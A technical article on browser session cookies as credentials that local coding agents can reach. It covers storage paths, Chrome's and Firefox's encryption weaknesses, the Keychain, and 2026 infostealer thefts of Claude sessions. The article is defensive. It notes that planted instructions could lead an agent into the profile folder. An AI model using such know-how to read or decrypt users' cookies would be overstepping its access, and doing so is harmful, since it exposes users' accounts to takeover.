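# Browser cookies and sessions as credentials that local coding agents can read

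## Why a session cookie works as a login, and where browsers keep it

A browser profile is the folder where a web browser keeps one user's cookies, saved passwords, history, extensions and settings. It is normally in the user's home directory, and on most systems any program the user starts can read it. Some of the cookies are session cookies, which a website gives the browser after sign-in and then accepts as proof of who the user is. Anyone who has a working session cookie can usually act on the site as that user, without the password or a second factor.

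A coding agent is an AI model that reads files and runs commands on a developer's computer to do programming work. Unless the developer confines it, it runs under the developer's own account and has the same access to files, including the profile folder of the browser in which the developer has signed in to email, a code host and perhaps a cloud provider's control panel. The agent rarely needs this folder, but it can still open it during an over-broad search, or because someone planted instructions in a web page or code repository that it read. What it could obtain there depends on the browser, the operating system, and whether the agent can only read files or can also run programs.

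### From the password to the cookie

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, is stateless, which means that nothing in the protocol itself connects one request with the one before. A site that wants to remember its users has to add the connection. MDN's *Session management*, a page in Mozilla's reference for web developers, describes the usual way, in which the server keeps a record of each session. With multi-factor authentication (MFA), which is sign-in that needs a second proof besides the password, it goes like this:

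1. The user types a password and the server checks it.
2. The server asks for the second proof, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a hardware key, and checks that too.
3. The server opens a record for the session, generates an identifier for it and sends the identifier to the browser as a cookie.
4. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to every later request to the site.
5. The server looks up the identifier, finds the record and treats the request as the user's.

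The later requests contain neither the password nor the code. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025), the draft of the current technical standard, gives an example in which the browser identifies the session with only a string of 16 characters. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's core protocols, has approved the draft as a Proposed Standard, according to its *Protocol Action* notice. Scott Helme, who writes about web security, goes through the same sequence and finds it rather absurd that all the work on passwords, one-time codes and passkeys still results in just a cookie.

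A secret that works for anyone who presents it is called a bearer credential, and an ordinary session cookie is one. The US government's rules on sign-in, which Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) set out in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, accept this arrangement. NIST, the standards institute that publishes the rules, bases a session on possession of a secret that the site issues at sign-in. The user's software may simply present the secret, or it may prove by cryptography that it holds it. Cookies normally work by simple presentation. (Device binding, a newer design, adds the cryptographic proof so that a copied cookie soon stops working.)

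Passkeys protect sign-in but not the session cookie issued afterwards. A passkey is a cryptographic key that the user's device or password manager holds and uses to sign a challenge from the site. This makes sign-in much harder to attack, because there is no password for a fake site to capture. But after sign-in, the server issues the same sort of cookie as it would for a password, and a thief who copies that cookie doesn't have to pass the sign-in checks.

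Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions*, built a Chrome extension that sent cookies to their own server, then loaded the copies into a fresh installation of Firefox. This opened their test accounts at several sites, including Google, Amazon and Facebook, without entering any credentials. Each site required a combination of cookies rather than a single one, but a program that can read them all can copy the whole set. The demonstration was small and used the researchers' own accounts, and some sites do watch for a session that moves to a new address or device. Still, the copies worked in a different browser, so the checks at these sites can't have been very strict.

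Encrypting or signing a cookie's contents does not stop a thief from using it, because the thief can send the value back exactly as the server wrote it without understanding it. Bingler and colleagues recommend doing both, but warn that neither prevents an attacker from moving a cookie to another browser or replaying it later.

The same design explains why a new password may leave an old session running. The server checks the password at sign-in and afterwards checks only the session, which lasts until it expires or the site revokes it. Many sites revoke other sessions when the user changes the password, but only if their developers have built that in. Accounts for Claude, Anthropic's AI service, have no password. Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?* explains that users sign in through Google or with an emailed link. Changing the email account's password therefore does not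 by itself end an open Claude session. The user has to press a log-out button in the account settings, which signs the account out on every device. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses separate authorisation tokens, which users remove on a different settings page.

### The Claude sessions stolen in 2026

In late August 2026 Anthropic emailed some Claude users to explain that it had just signed them out because infostealers had taken their sessions. An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, cookies and other credentials from a computer and sends them to its operator. One recipient posted the email on Reddit. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) quotes the list of programs Anthropic had identified: Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs. Phones and tablets did not appear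 to be involved, and Anthropic had no reason to think the malware had come through Claude. The user who posted the email traced the infection to a pirated game.

The malware seems to have collected Claude sessions along with other data, without targeting them. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Anthropic as telling users that the malware may have been on their machines for some time, collecting whatever it found, and that a "bad actor" had now begun to pick out the Claude sessions from the stolen data.

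The thieves got computing time that other people had paid for. Anthropic told users that theft was the likely cause if their usage limits had seemed to refill and then drain while they were away. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (2026) explains that the bill could exceed the subscription, because subscribers can prepay for extra usage credits and have the service buy more automatically when the balance runs low. A thief in such an account could use up the allowance, then the credits, and then trigger further purchases. Thieves could also use any data the account exposed to commit fraud.

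Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed the saved payment cards and refunded the charges that it identified as unauthorised. Its instructions to users came in a definite order:

1. Scan the computer and remove the malware.
2. Give the email account used for Claude a new password and turn on two-factor authentication.
3. Change the passwords saved in the browser, and check card statements if the browser held card details.
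4. Only then add a payment card to Claude again.

The order matters because every sign-in produces a new cookie. If the infostealer is still running, it can copy that cookie and the new passwords. Zorz adds that once the machine is clean, the user should also end the sessions at all other services, since the malware probably took those cookies too.

Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analyzes infostealer data that someone released for free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta, which sells sign-in services and has a product to recommend for this problem, found 561 Anthropic sign-in tokens on 404 of the machines, and 164 of the tokens had not yet expired. It also found 9,829 Google account tokens on 4,144 machines, and 9,213 of those tokens were unexpired.

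Okta concludes that most of the machines had AI-related session tokens, but that holds only if every Google sign-in counts as an AI account, because Google uses one sign-in for all its services. Anthropic's tokens were on about 7 percent of the machines. A site may also reject a token whose expiry date hasn't passed, because the user may have logged out. Even with both caveats, these tokens came from a single free sample, which Okta itself calls relatively small.

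### Cookies that outlast the browser window

A server can set a cookie's lifetime with either of two attributes, which are settings sent along with the value. Expires is a date, and Max-Age is a number of seconds. According to a later copy of *Cookies* (Bingler, 2026), a browser that receives neither keeps the cookie until "the current session is over", and the browser's makers decide what that means. Usually the session ends when the user closes the browser. But a browser set to reopen the previous tabs may also save these cookies to disk, so that the tabs come back signed in.

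A cookie with an expiry date is persistent, meaning the browser writes it to disk and it survives a restart. Some web documentation reserves "session cookie" for cookies that are deleted when the browser closes, but security researchers, including Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes, commonly use the term for any cookie that represents a signed-in session. In that broader sense, a session cookie can stay on disk for months, and the ones stored this way are the concern when programs can read local files.

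NIST advises that session secrets that work as bearer tokens should not survive a restart of the program or the device. Consumer sites commonly ignore this, presumably because few people want to sign in again after every restart. Bingler and colleagues suggest two weeks as a reasonable life for a typical session identifier. According to Anthropic, a Claude session lasts 28 days, and any action on the site, even reloading a page, can restart the 28 days. A regular user may therefore never have to sign in again. A thief who uses the session regularly could also keep access indefinitely, unless Anthropic spots the misuse or the user logs out everywhere.

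### What HttpOnly, Secure and SameSite protect

A careful site sets three other attributes on its session cookie for security. Secure makes the browser send the cookie only over an encrypted connection, and HttpOnly makes it withhold the cookie from scripts running in the page. SameSite controls whether the browser includes the cookie in requests that start from another site. The browser leaves the cookie out under "Strict", includes it under "Lax" when the user follows an ordinary link, and always includes it under "None".

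These are all instructions to the browser about how to handle the cookie in web traffic. They help protect against eavesdroppers on the network, hostile code in a page, and sites that try to trigger actions elsewhere in the user's name. They don't restrict a program that opens the cookie file on disk. The file stores the HttpOnly flag in one column and the cookie's value in another, so a program can copy the value and ignore the flag.

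To the server, a request from a thief's browser can also look the same as one from the original browser. The browser sends back only the cookie's name and value, and Bingler points out that the server cannot determine from these when the cookie will expire or whether it has the Secure or HttpOnly attribute.

### Where the profile lies and what the database shows

Somé, Durumeric and colleagues (2025) found in *User Profiles* that modern browsers store sensitive data in the user's home directory with few controls on who can read or change it. The Tor Browser is an exception because it saves little or nothing. Safari was better protected than the rest and resisted most of the attacks they tried. The table gives the default folders they list, relative to the home directory.

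| Browser | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | `.config/google-chrome/` | `Library/Application Support/Google/Chrome/` | `AppData\Local\Google\Chrome\User Data\` |
| Edge | `.config/microsoft-edge/` | `Library/Application Support/Microsoft Edge/` | `AppData\Local\Microsoft\Edge\User Data\` |
| Firefox | `.mozilla/firefox/` | `Library/Application Support/Firefox/Profiles/` | `AppData\Roaming\Mozilla\Firefox\Profiles\` |
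| Safari | not available | `Library/Safari/` | not available |

These paths are defaults, so a rule that blocks only them will miss some profiles. Chrome and Firefox both let the user choose a different folder at launch, and Snap and Flatpak packages on Linux keep their data in their own directories. Inside Chrome's folder, the first profile is called `Default`, and additional profiles are stored next to it. Firefox gives each profile a name that begins with a random string. Brave, Opera and Vivaldi are built on Chromium, Chrome's open-source base, and store much the same data in their own folders.

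Both browser families keep cookies in a SQLite database, which is a single file called `Cookies` in Chromium and `cookies.sqlite` in Firefox. Each row is one cookie, with columns for the site, the cookie's name, its value, its expiry date and its flags. Firefox encrypts none of these columns, and Chromium encrypts only the value. So even a program that can't decrypt anything can read which sites have set cookies, roughly when the user last visited them, and often, from the cookie names, where the user has an account.

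A browser profile can also hold sessions outside its cookies. Many web applications keep sign-in tokens in site storage, an area of the profile where a page's scripts can save data. Okta describes two common forms. A JSON Web Token (JWT) contains the user's permissions and a signature from the site, so a server can accept it without looking anything up. An encrypted version hides the contents from everyone but the site. Okta found 44,791 distinct JWTs in its batch and judged 555 of them likely to be sign-ins for AI services. It also found 2,937 encrypted tokens related to sign-in, most of them from OpenAI. Most of the JWTs were valid for between a few minutes and an hour, but the application can use a longer-lived refresh token to get new ones, and malware can take that token too. The profile also contains saved passwords, as well as extensions that may hold their own tokens.

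People disagree about whether browsers should protect these files. Browser makers have traditionally treated the problem as out of scope, arguing that software running as the user could also tamper with the browser itself. When Somé and colleagues reported their findings, some vendors proposed safeguards, while others replied that protecting files is the operating system's job. The researchers answer that malicious software packages already target these files, and that vendors conceded the point when they encrypted some of them. The out-of-scope argument looks even weaker for coding agents. An agent that comes across a browser profile during a search isn't trying to tamper with anything, so a barrier that a determined attacker could bypass may be enough to stop it.

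### Encryption at rest

Encryption at rest means that a program encrypts data before writing it to disk. A website may separately encrypt its own cookies. A thief can replay a cookie that the site encrypted without decrypting it, because the site expects to get it back in that form. But the thief must first remove any encryption the browser added, because the site would not recognise the cookie with it.

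How much protection this gives depends on where the encrypted data and the key are stored, and who may use the key. According to Somé and colleagues, for example, Firefox encrypts saved passwords and keeps them in one file in the profile folder. The key is in another file in the same folder, itself encrypted using a primary password, which is empty unless the user sets one. By default, then, anyone who can read the folder can decrypt the passwords.

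The usual improvement is to protect the browser's encryption key, or the secret needed to obtain it, with a key store. This is an operating system service that holds or unlocks the key: the Keychain on macOS, a keyring on Linux, and on Windows the Data Protection API (DPAPI), which encrypts data so that programs running as the same user can decrypt it. A coding agent with file-only access can read the home directory but can't reach the key store, so it can't decrypt the cookie values. An agent with command access can run programs as the user, and one of those programs may be able to get the key from the operating system. Whether it can depends on the key store, since some release a key to any program run by the same user and others check which program made the request.

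A browser may compute the key from another secret instead of storing it. This is called key derivation, and it turns a password or similar input into a key of the right length. The calculation usually mixes in an extra value called a salt and repeats many times, which slows down anyone trying to guess the input. The browser must be able to compute the same key again later, so a derived key is only as secret as its input. A long random string in a key store produces a strong key, but repetition doesn't protect a key derived from an empty input or a constant in the browser's published source code, because an attacker doesn't have to guess the input.

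Chrome begins each encrypted value with a three-character version prefix, `v10`, `v11` or `v20`, so that it can tell which key to use. A program can read the prefix without any key. One database may contain more than one prefix, since cookies from before a change in the encryption can remain alongside newer ones. On Linux, `v11` means that the key depends on a secret in the keyring. On Windows, `v20` means app-bound encryption, which Chrome has used since 2024 and in which a privileged service checks which program is requesting the key before releasing it. The meaning of `v10` depends on the operating system. The key depends on the Keychain on macOS, is protected by DPAPI on Windows, and is the same fixed key on every computer on Linux.

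## Firefox, Electron apps and Chrome on Linux: cookies with weak or no encryption

Firefox stores cookie values unencrypted on Linux, macOS and Windows, so any program that can open the profile folder can copy a working login from it. In late 2025, Firefox developer Nikolas Wipper opened a plan on Mozilla's bug tracker, *Encrypt sensitive storage*, acknowledging that anyone with access to the profile files can read the history and cookies. Wipper adds that Chrome already encrypts this data, which is true of cookies and passwords but not of history.

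Somé and colleagues compared what attackers with different kinds of access could do to each browser. An attacker who could only read files could take over sessions in Firefox but not in Chromium. But on Linux, Chromium sometimes has no secret key to encrypt with, and then it loses this advantage.

A web developer ran into this difference in 2020 and described it in a comment on *Cookies need to be encrypted when stored on disk*, a much older request on Mozilla's tracker. The developer had installed Yandex Browser on a Mac to test an extension. When the browser first opened, macOS prompted the developer to let it use Chrome's stored key, and the developer refused. No such prompt appeared for Firefox, and Yandex Browser already had the open Firefox tabs, the browsing history and live sessions at Gmail, GitHub, Facebook and Twitter. It was presumably importing data to make switching easier,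 as new browsers often do, but a malicious package could have read the same files.

### What the primary password leaves out

Firefox lets the user set a primary password, which protects saved passwords but leaves the cookie database readable. Any program that can read the profile folder can therefore access every saved session, even if the primary password is strong.

Users have long asked for Firefox's primary password to encrypt cookies too. In 2005 ivan.icin, in *master password should (optionally) encrypt more data*, argued that cookies were probably the most important data to add, because many sites sign a returning user in from the cookie alone. Years later enzonunes15 made the same request in *Make Primary Password encrypt cookie db too*, which Mozilla closed as a duplicate. A primary password is still worth setting to protect saved passwords.

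### Cookies in the session-restore files

Firefox stores cookies that have no expiry date in the files it uses to restore open windows and tabs after a crash or restart, not in its main cookie database. It compresses these files but does not encrypt them.

A rule that blocks access only to `cookies.sqlite` will therefore miss some sessions. These may well be the more sensitive ones, because sites with stricter security are more likely to use cookies meant to expire when the browser closes.

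In *Prevent Session Storage from storing session cookies unencrypted on disk*, an entry from mid-2026, the developer simonf wrote that Firefox Enterprise, Mozilla's edition for organisations, must not leave session data unencrypted. According to the same entry, the work does not fit the priorities of the team responsible for session restore. The proposed workaround was an option to turn off session restore entirely, which would also prevent it from recovering tabs.

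### Why Mozilla refused, and what it is building now

The request on which the Yandex story appears is about 25 years old. It began when a user called webmaster raised a different concern, that people would edit their own cookie files to impersonate others on badly designed sites. Mozilla's developers refused to encrypt the file. They replied that anyone able to forge a cookie could also modify the open-source browser or send the cookie with another program, and that preventing impersonation was the sites' responsibility.

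That was a good answer to forgery by the browser's own user, but it barely addresses theft by another program. In a theft, the user wants the cookie kept secret, and encryption can help as long as the thief can't get the key. Mozilla eventually reopened the request. A developer then declined to prioritize it because it depended on unfinished work, but wrote that it should go on the roadmap once the supporting code existed. In 2025 Mozilla received *High-Impact Cookie Theft Vulnerability On Firefox*, a report that a local attacker could take all of Firefox's cookies without administrator rights, and closed it as a duplicate of the old request. So Mozilla has been treating unencrypted cookies as a missing feature rather than a security flaw. However, Somé and colleagues found its security team keen to deal with attackers who have file access.

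Much of the supporting code now exists. According to Wipper's *Automatically encrypt SQLite databases on disk*, Firefox would give each database in the profile its own key and encrypt those keys with another, which Mozilla's developers call the wrapping key.

The version for ordinary Firefox writes the wrapping key, unencrypted, to another file in the same profile. According to a patch description, any program with the same user's file access could take the key, "defeating the encryption layer's confidentiality story". The encryption would therefore protect the cookies from a thief who copied only the cookie database, but not from one who copied the whole profile folder.

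Wipper first planned to derive keys from the primary password and use the operating system's key stores later. In June 2026, Mozilla's main source code used the locally stored key instead, and encryption was disabled by default, according to a Mozilla test for the feature. Enabling it in that form would give little protection against an agent that can read the whole profile.

Firefox Enterprise, first released on 13 October 2026, can keep the secret in a safer place, outside the profile. Employees must sign in through their organisation before they can browse, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Enterprise 158.0* release notes. The organisation's management server can then supply a secret that protects the wrapping key, so the files in the profile are no longer enough by themselves to unlock that key. In September 2026, Wipper confirmed in *SQLite encryption should use profileEncryption KEK instead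 of sqlite KEK* that the browser's key storage already used the sign-in secret for its databases.

In the Enterprise design described in the patches, one profile's key stays on disk. The profile belongs to the small launcher that handles sign-in, which has to open it before the secret arrives. It contains cookies for the organisation's single sign-on, and one of those could open more services than any other cookie on the machine, although the patch description calls the profile's sensitivity bounded. The developers left this gap for a follow-up.

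### Electron apps and their separate cookie stores

Electron is a framework for building desktop programs out of web pages. It includes Chromium, and Slack, Discord and Visual Studio Code all use it. Each app stores cookies in a Chromium-format database in its own data folder, which on Linux is normally inside `.config`, under the app's name. A rule that blocks access only to Chrome's and Firefox's folders leaves these databases readable, and a session in a company's chat app can be as useful to a thief as one in a browser.

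Chrome encrypts cookie values by default, but an Electron app does so only if its developer turns encryption on. The setting is a "fuse", a switch the developer sets when packaging the app. Electron's documentation as of 2025 listed this fuse as off by default, which leaves cookie values in plain text. It also described turning the fuse on as a one-way change, because an app can't read its encrypted cookies if the fuse is later turned off. Each app's build determines whether its cookies are encrypted, so two Electron apps on the same computer may differ.

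When the cookie encryption fuse is on, Electron uses the same key stores as Chrome and has the same weaknesses on Linux. Developers can also encrypt individual secrets, such as sign-in tokens, with Electron's separate safeStorage feature. An app's folder may therefore contain a well-protected token next to a plain-text cookie for the same account.

### How Chrome makes its key on Linux

The Linux encryption code in Chromium (2016), as it stood in late 2025, works like this:

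1. Chromium asks the desktop's keyring for a random secret that it keeps there.
2. It turns the secret into a 128-bit key with PBKDF2-HMAC-SHA1, a standard key-derivation function, using a fixed salt and one iteration.
3. It encrypts the value with AES-128 in CBC mode and writes `v11` in front of the result.
4. If it can't get a secret from the keyring, it encrypts the value with a constant key and writes `v10` in front.

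PBKDF2 usually repeats its calculation many thousands of times. With a single iteration and a key this short, it reduces to

key = first 16 bytes of HMAC-SHA1(secret, salt ‖ 1)

where HMAC-SHA1 is a hash that depends on a secret, ‖ means joining two strings, and 1 is a block number. One iteration would be a serious weakness for a password that a person had chosen, but it hardly matters for the long random string behind `v11`.

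For `v10`, the number of iterations makes no difference because the input is a fixed word in the source code. The note to a later code change, Chromium's *oscrypt*, points out that the `v10` key is therefore a constant too. The developers replaced the calculation in the source with the finished key, which simplified the code without changing the security.

CBC mode encrypts a value in blocks of 16 bytes and mixes each block with the encrypted block before it. The first block has none before it, so it needs a starting value, which ideally differs every time. Chromium uses 16 spaces for every cookie, so identical inputs under the same key produce identical encrypted text. An observer without the key can see that they match, which reveals much less than the cookie itself would.

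### What a published key still does

Chromium's developers don't regard `v10` as real encryption. They call it obfuscation in their code, and the function that reports whether encryption is available returns "no" when only the constant key is available.

Obfuscation gives some protection against accidental exposure. An agent that searches the home directory for text won't find a readable session cookie in a `v10` database, and opening the file won't put a working login into its conversation log. A language model that can only read files is also unlikely to do the AES decryption by itself. But anyone the agent sends the file to can decrypt it anywhere, without anything else from the victim's computer, and an agent that can run commands can decrypt it directly.

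*Local Data Encryption in Chromium* (2020) advises people worried about device theft to use full-disk encryption, and notes that Chromium leaves some data, such as the browser cache, unencrypted. Full-disk encryption makes up for the weak `v10` key when a thief takes a laptop that is switched off. Once the user has started the computer and signed in, the operating system decrypts files for every program with permission to read them, including the agent.

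### When Chrome falls back to it

Chromium automatically chooses a key store based on the desktop environment. Chromium's *Linux Password Storage*, an old guide to the settings, says the browser falls back to the "basic" store if it can't find that one, and describes basic as plain text. Today's code encrypts data in basic with the constant key, which is only a small improvement.

The fallback happens in several situations:

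- The computer has no keyring service. This is normal on servers and in containers, and some lightweight Linux desktops don't start one either.
- Somebody has chosen the basic store in the browser's launch settings. Playwright and Puppeteer, two tools that developers and coding agents use to drive a browser for testing, choose it by default. A profile that one of them creates can have `v10` cookies even on a desktop with a working keyring.
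- The keyring exists but doesn't hand over the secret, for example because the user dismissed the request to unlock it.
- The browser's packaging cuts it off from the keyring, as in Ubuntu's Snap package.

In the 2016 code, Chromium tries only once per run to get the secret. If the user dismisses the prompt, Chromium uses the constant for the rest of that run and encrypts new cookies with a `v10` key. It also can't decrypt the older `v11` cookies, so the user may seem to have been signed out everywhere, sign in again, and create a new set of cookies encrypted with the publicly known key.

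The `v11` prefix doesn't guarantee that a value was encrypted with a secret key either. The code derives a key from whatever the keyring returns, and if that is an empty string, the key is another constant. Chromium's developers added a workaround that tries this key when normal decryption fails, and they collect statistics on how often it succeeds. They would have had little reason to add it unless some `v11` values on real computers had been encrypted this way, though that doesn't show how common the problem is.

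### The Snap package

Snap is a packaging format from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. Each snap program runs in a sandbox and needs named permissions to access other parts of the system. Ubuntu distributes Chromium as a snap. Google packages Chrome for Linux in ordinary formats, so the problem affects Chromium users on Ubuntu, not Chrome users in general.

*Snap uses hardcoded key and salt for password and cookie encryption*, a bug report on Ubuntu's tracker, Launchpad, compares Chromium on Debian and Ubuntu, both with the GNOME desktop and its keyring. On Debian, Chromium used the keyring. On Ubuntu, the Snap version encrypted passwords and cookies with the published key and kept the databases in the user's `snap` folder. The Snap sandbox limits what Chromium can reach, but it doesn't stop an ordinary program outside the sandbox from reading that folder. The reporter called this a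 regression from Debian, though not necessarily a vulnerability. In November 2025 the report still had the status "Won't Fix".

In *Auto-connecting the cups-control and password-manager-service interfaces for the chromium snap*, reviewers voted two to one against giving the package automatic access to the keyring. One opponent found the idea terrifying and thought Chromium should have its own encrypted database with its own master password. The refusal protected the other secrets in the keyring from a compromised browser, but it left the browser's cookies encrypted with a key that anyone can look up. When Ubuntu moved people from the older package to the Snap, their saved passwords also seemed to vanish, because they were still in the keyring and Chromium could no longer reach them.

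Users can grant the permission themselves, as an Ubuntu developer explained in reply to Erlenmayr in *Doesn't store encrypted passwords unless interface is connected*. Few are likely to do so, since they can't see which key Chromium is using during normal browsing.

### What the keyring adds, and for whom

On most Linux desktops, programs use a shared interface called the Secret Service to store secrets in the keyring and request them. It runs over D-Bus, the message system that connects desktop programs. GNOME Keyring, KDE's KWallet and the password manager KeePassXC all support the Secret Service. The keyring encrypts its file, usually with the login password, and the desktop unlocks it when the user signs in.

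This works well against an agent that can only read files, unless the keyring has a blank password, which people sometimes set to avoid a prompt after automatic login. GNOME Keyring then saves its secrets unencrypted, so the agent can read the key.

An agent that can run commands can request Chrome's secret from the keyring. Once unlocked, the keyring generally gives secrets to any program that the same user runs, and it has no dependable way to reserve Chrome's secret for Chrome. In a Launchpad discussion of the Snap problem, a participant relayed a warning that other Snaps with keyring access could also read Chromium's passwords. The participant called the arrangement "kind of broken" and suggested a restricted store in which each Snap could read and write only its own passwords. A coding agent running outside a sandbox doesn't need the Snap permission to reach the keyring.

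Some keyrings can ask the user before giving a program access. KWallet can request approval when a new program tries to open a wallet, but it identifies the program by a name that the program supplies. KeePassXC has a setting that asks for confirmation before it releases an entry. These prompts may at least alert the user to an unexpected request. A sandbox that blocks the agent from D-Bus is more reliable, because an agent that can run commands then has little more access than one that can only read files.

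The keyring also doesn't protect against tampering with the cookie database. Somé and colleagues found that an attacker who could write to a Chromium profile could get the cookies without learning the key. In the versions they tested, encrypted values weren't tied to their sites, so an attacker could alter the database to make the browser decrypt a cookie and send it to the wrong site. The attack works only if the user starts the browser afterwards. This is a reason to deny agents write access to the profile even where the encryption key is safe.

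### The newer key providers

Chromium's developers are replacing the encryption code described above. *OS Crypt Async*, the guide to the new code, describes how separate components called key providers supply the keys. The browser requests a key asynchronously, so it continues starting up while it waits.

The guide recommends that developers move each kind of data in three stages. First, they switch to the new code but keep writing the old format, so they can undo the change without losing anything. Then they start writing new values with the new keys. Finally, they decrypt the old values and re-encrypt them. Older cookies keep their old protection until that last step.

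On Linux, one of the providers gets its key from the Secret Service or directly from KWallet. Its source file, from Chromium (2024), lists 21 outcomes other than success, including a missing service, a failed unlock, an empty secret and a deadlock in GNOME Keyring. The provider now treats an empty secret as a separate error, whereas the older code would have made a key from it. It looks for the keyring entry under the same labels as the older code, so it can find the secret that an existing installation uses. The provider doesn't change who can ask the keyring for that secret.

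Sandboxed programs can instead use the secret portal, a service outside the sandbox that gives a program a key without opening the rest of the keyring to it. A later contributor to the Snap permissions discussion proposed using the portal to resolve the dispute, because Chromium's Snap already seemed to have the necessary permission. The contributor got a proof of concept working on Ubuntu 22.04 and newer releases, and suggested keeping the existing behaviour on older ones. The portal would give the Snap a real secret in place of the public constant, but it would not stop an agent running outside a sandbox from accessing the keyring directly.

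By August 2026, Chromium's cookie encryption used the new system. The guide does not name the default provider on Linux. A provider's presence in the source code doesn't show that it is the default, because Chromium can use a provider to read old values without using it to write new ones. The prefixes on a profile's newest cookies are better evidence of which provider is in use than any general statement about Chrome's default.

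## macOS: Chrome's key in the Keychain and Safari's protected folder

On a Mac, Chrome encrypts its cookies using a secret that it keeps in the Keychain. Unlike most Linux keyrings, the Keychain checks which program is requesting the secret, and macOS prompts the user if that program isn't on the secret's list of allowed programs. For Safari, macOS instead stops other programs from opening the folders that hold the browser's data unless the user has given them access.

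For years Chrome's folder had no such barrier, so any program could copy the encrypted cookies. Apple changed this for Chrome and three other browsers in macOS 27, released in September 2026.

### From a random password to a cookie key

When Chrome needs its key, it looks in the Keychain for an item named "Chrome Safe Storage". If it finds none, it generates a password with 128 bits of randomness and saves it under that name. The name is in English on every Mac because Chrome would lose its encrypted data if the name changed with the system language, according to a comment in the source file from Chromium (2025). Chromium has a separate item, "Chromium Safe Storage".

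Chrome then derives a 128-bit AES key from the password. Chromium's macOS code uses the same function as on Linux, PBKDF2-HMAC-SHA1 with a fixed salt, but with 1,003 iterations instead of one. It encrypts each cookie value in CBC mode and puts `v10` in front. Unlike on Linux, this prefix doesn't normally mean that the key is published.

The 1,003 iterations add practically no protection to a random 128-bit password. Such a password has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so at a trillion guesses a second the search would take around 5 × 10^18 years on average, even with a single iteration. An attacker could also skip the derivation and guess the AES key directly, since it too is 128 bits long. Even for a password that a person had chosen, the iterations would give only limited protection. An attacker with a list of a billion likely passwords would need about a trillion hash calculations,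 which a modern graphics card can do in minutes.

If Chrome can't get the password, for example because the user denied it access, encryption fails. Chromium's newer version of this code reports the key as temporarily unavailable. Unlike the Linux code, neither version falls back to a published key.

The one exception is a stand-in keychain for automated tests, whose password is a fixed word in the source code. Playwright and Puppeteer turn it on by default, so the profiles they create on a Mac can contain cookies that anyone can decrypt. These cookies have the same `v10` prefix as properly protected ones.

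### How macOS decides who may use the item

Each item like Chrome's has an access control list. Its entries pair operations, such as decrypting, with the programs trusted to carry them out. Apple's *Access Control Lists* describes three possible outcomes when a program asks to use an item:

- If no entry covers the operation, macOS refuses.
- If an entry covers it and names the program, macOS allows it without involving the user.
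- If an entry covers it but doesn't name the program, macOS prompts the user to choose Deny, Allow or Always Allow.

Chrome is on the list from the start because it created the Keychain item. Any other program normally triggers the prompt. The web developer who installed Yandex Browser saw this prompt and refused to let the browser use Chrome's key.

These lists belong to the older of the Mac's two keychain systems. Quinn explains in *On Mac Keychains* that the newer one, the data protection keychain, instead gives access to groups of programs based on permissions in their code signatures. Only the newer system can require a fingerprint or face scan for an item. Chrome's key is in the older one, so another developer's program can prompt the user for access to it.

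A code signature is a cryptographic seal that identifies a program's developer and reveals any later changes to the program. macOS checks the signature because malware can easily copy a program's name or icon. According to a reply in *Keychain access prompt on app upgrade*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the check uses the program's "designated requirement", a rule in the signature that defines which programs count as the same one, so that an ordinary update keeps its access. The developer who started the thread had signed an app with a certificate from another issuer, and macOS prompted users again after an upgrade. Prompts like this can get people into the habit of approving Keychain requests without much thought.

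macOS also compares the developers' teams, which are the accounts under which Apple registers them. Dhananjay, in *Getting prompt for accessing key in keychain even when access is allowed*, had set a key to allow every application and still got a prompt. An Apple engineer replied that since around OS X 10.9, a program from one team can't read another team's items without a security alert. A careless setting on the list is therefore not always enough to open an item silently.

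"Always Allow" adds the requesting program to the list. According to Apple's help text, the program can then retrieve the password without further authorisation or notice. macOS may withhold this option if the program seems to have been modified since its developer signed it.

### When an agent's command requests the key

An agent that can only read files can't request the key from the Keychain, so the values in any Chrome cookie database it copies stay encrypted. It may also be able to copy the user's keychain file, which is in the home directory too. That file is encrypted, normally with the login password. Someone with both files could try to guess the login password on another computer, and a weak one would be much easier to guess than Chrome's random password.

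An agent with command access can run a program that requests the "Chrome Safe Storage" password. macOS then prompts the user, who must enter the keychain password to approve the request. Without approval, the agent has only the encrypted values. Once the user approves, the program can compute the key from the Chrome Safe Storage password and decrypt every cookie in the profile, along with the saved passwords, which Chrome protects with the same key. The user can't approve access for just one site.

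"Allow", unlike "Always Allow", covers only one request, but the program can keep the password it receives. Chrome keeps using the same password for as long as the Keychain item exists, so a copy kept by an agent or in a log can also be used to decrypt cookies that Chrome saves months later. Deleting the item would make Chrome generate a new password, but Chrome could then no longer read the cookies and passwords it had saved under the old one.

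The prompt may also not mention the agent, because it names the program that made the request, which could be a general-purpose tool included with macOS or the interpreter that runs a script. A developer who sees an unfamiliar name during a long task may assume that the task requires it. If the developer chooses "Always Allow", macOS adds the named program to the list, and any other program that can run it may then be able to get Chrome's password without a prompt.

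Malware can get around this prompt by stealing the login password, which usually unlocks the keychain as well. Infostealers for macOS commonly display a fake system dialog that asks for it. A coding agent can get the same access by accident if a developer types the login password into the conversation or saves it in a script so that the agent can run administrator commands. A sandbox that blocks the Keychain service stops the agent from making requests to it, but a password that has been disclosed remains compromised.

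### Privacy permissions and Full Disk Access

macOS protects files with a separate system called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). bdash's *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) describes it as the part of macOS that records which applications may use which sensitive resources. These include the camera, the user's location and contacts, the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, and the data of some other apps. TCC applies to command-line tools too, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) points out, so it also affects agents that run in a terminal.

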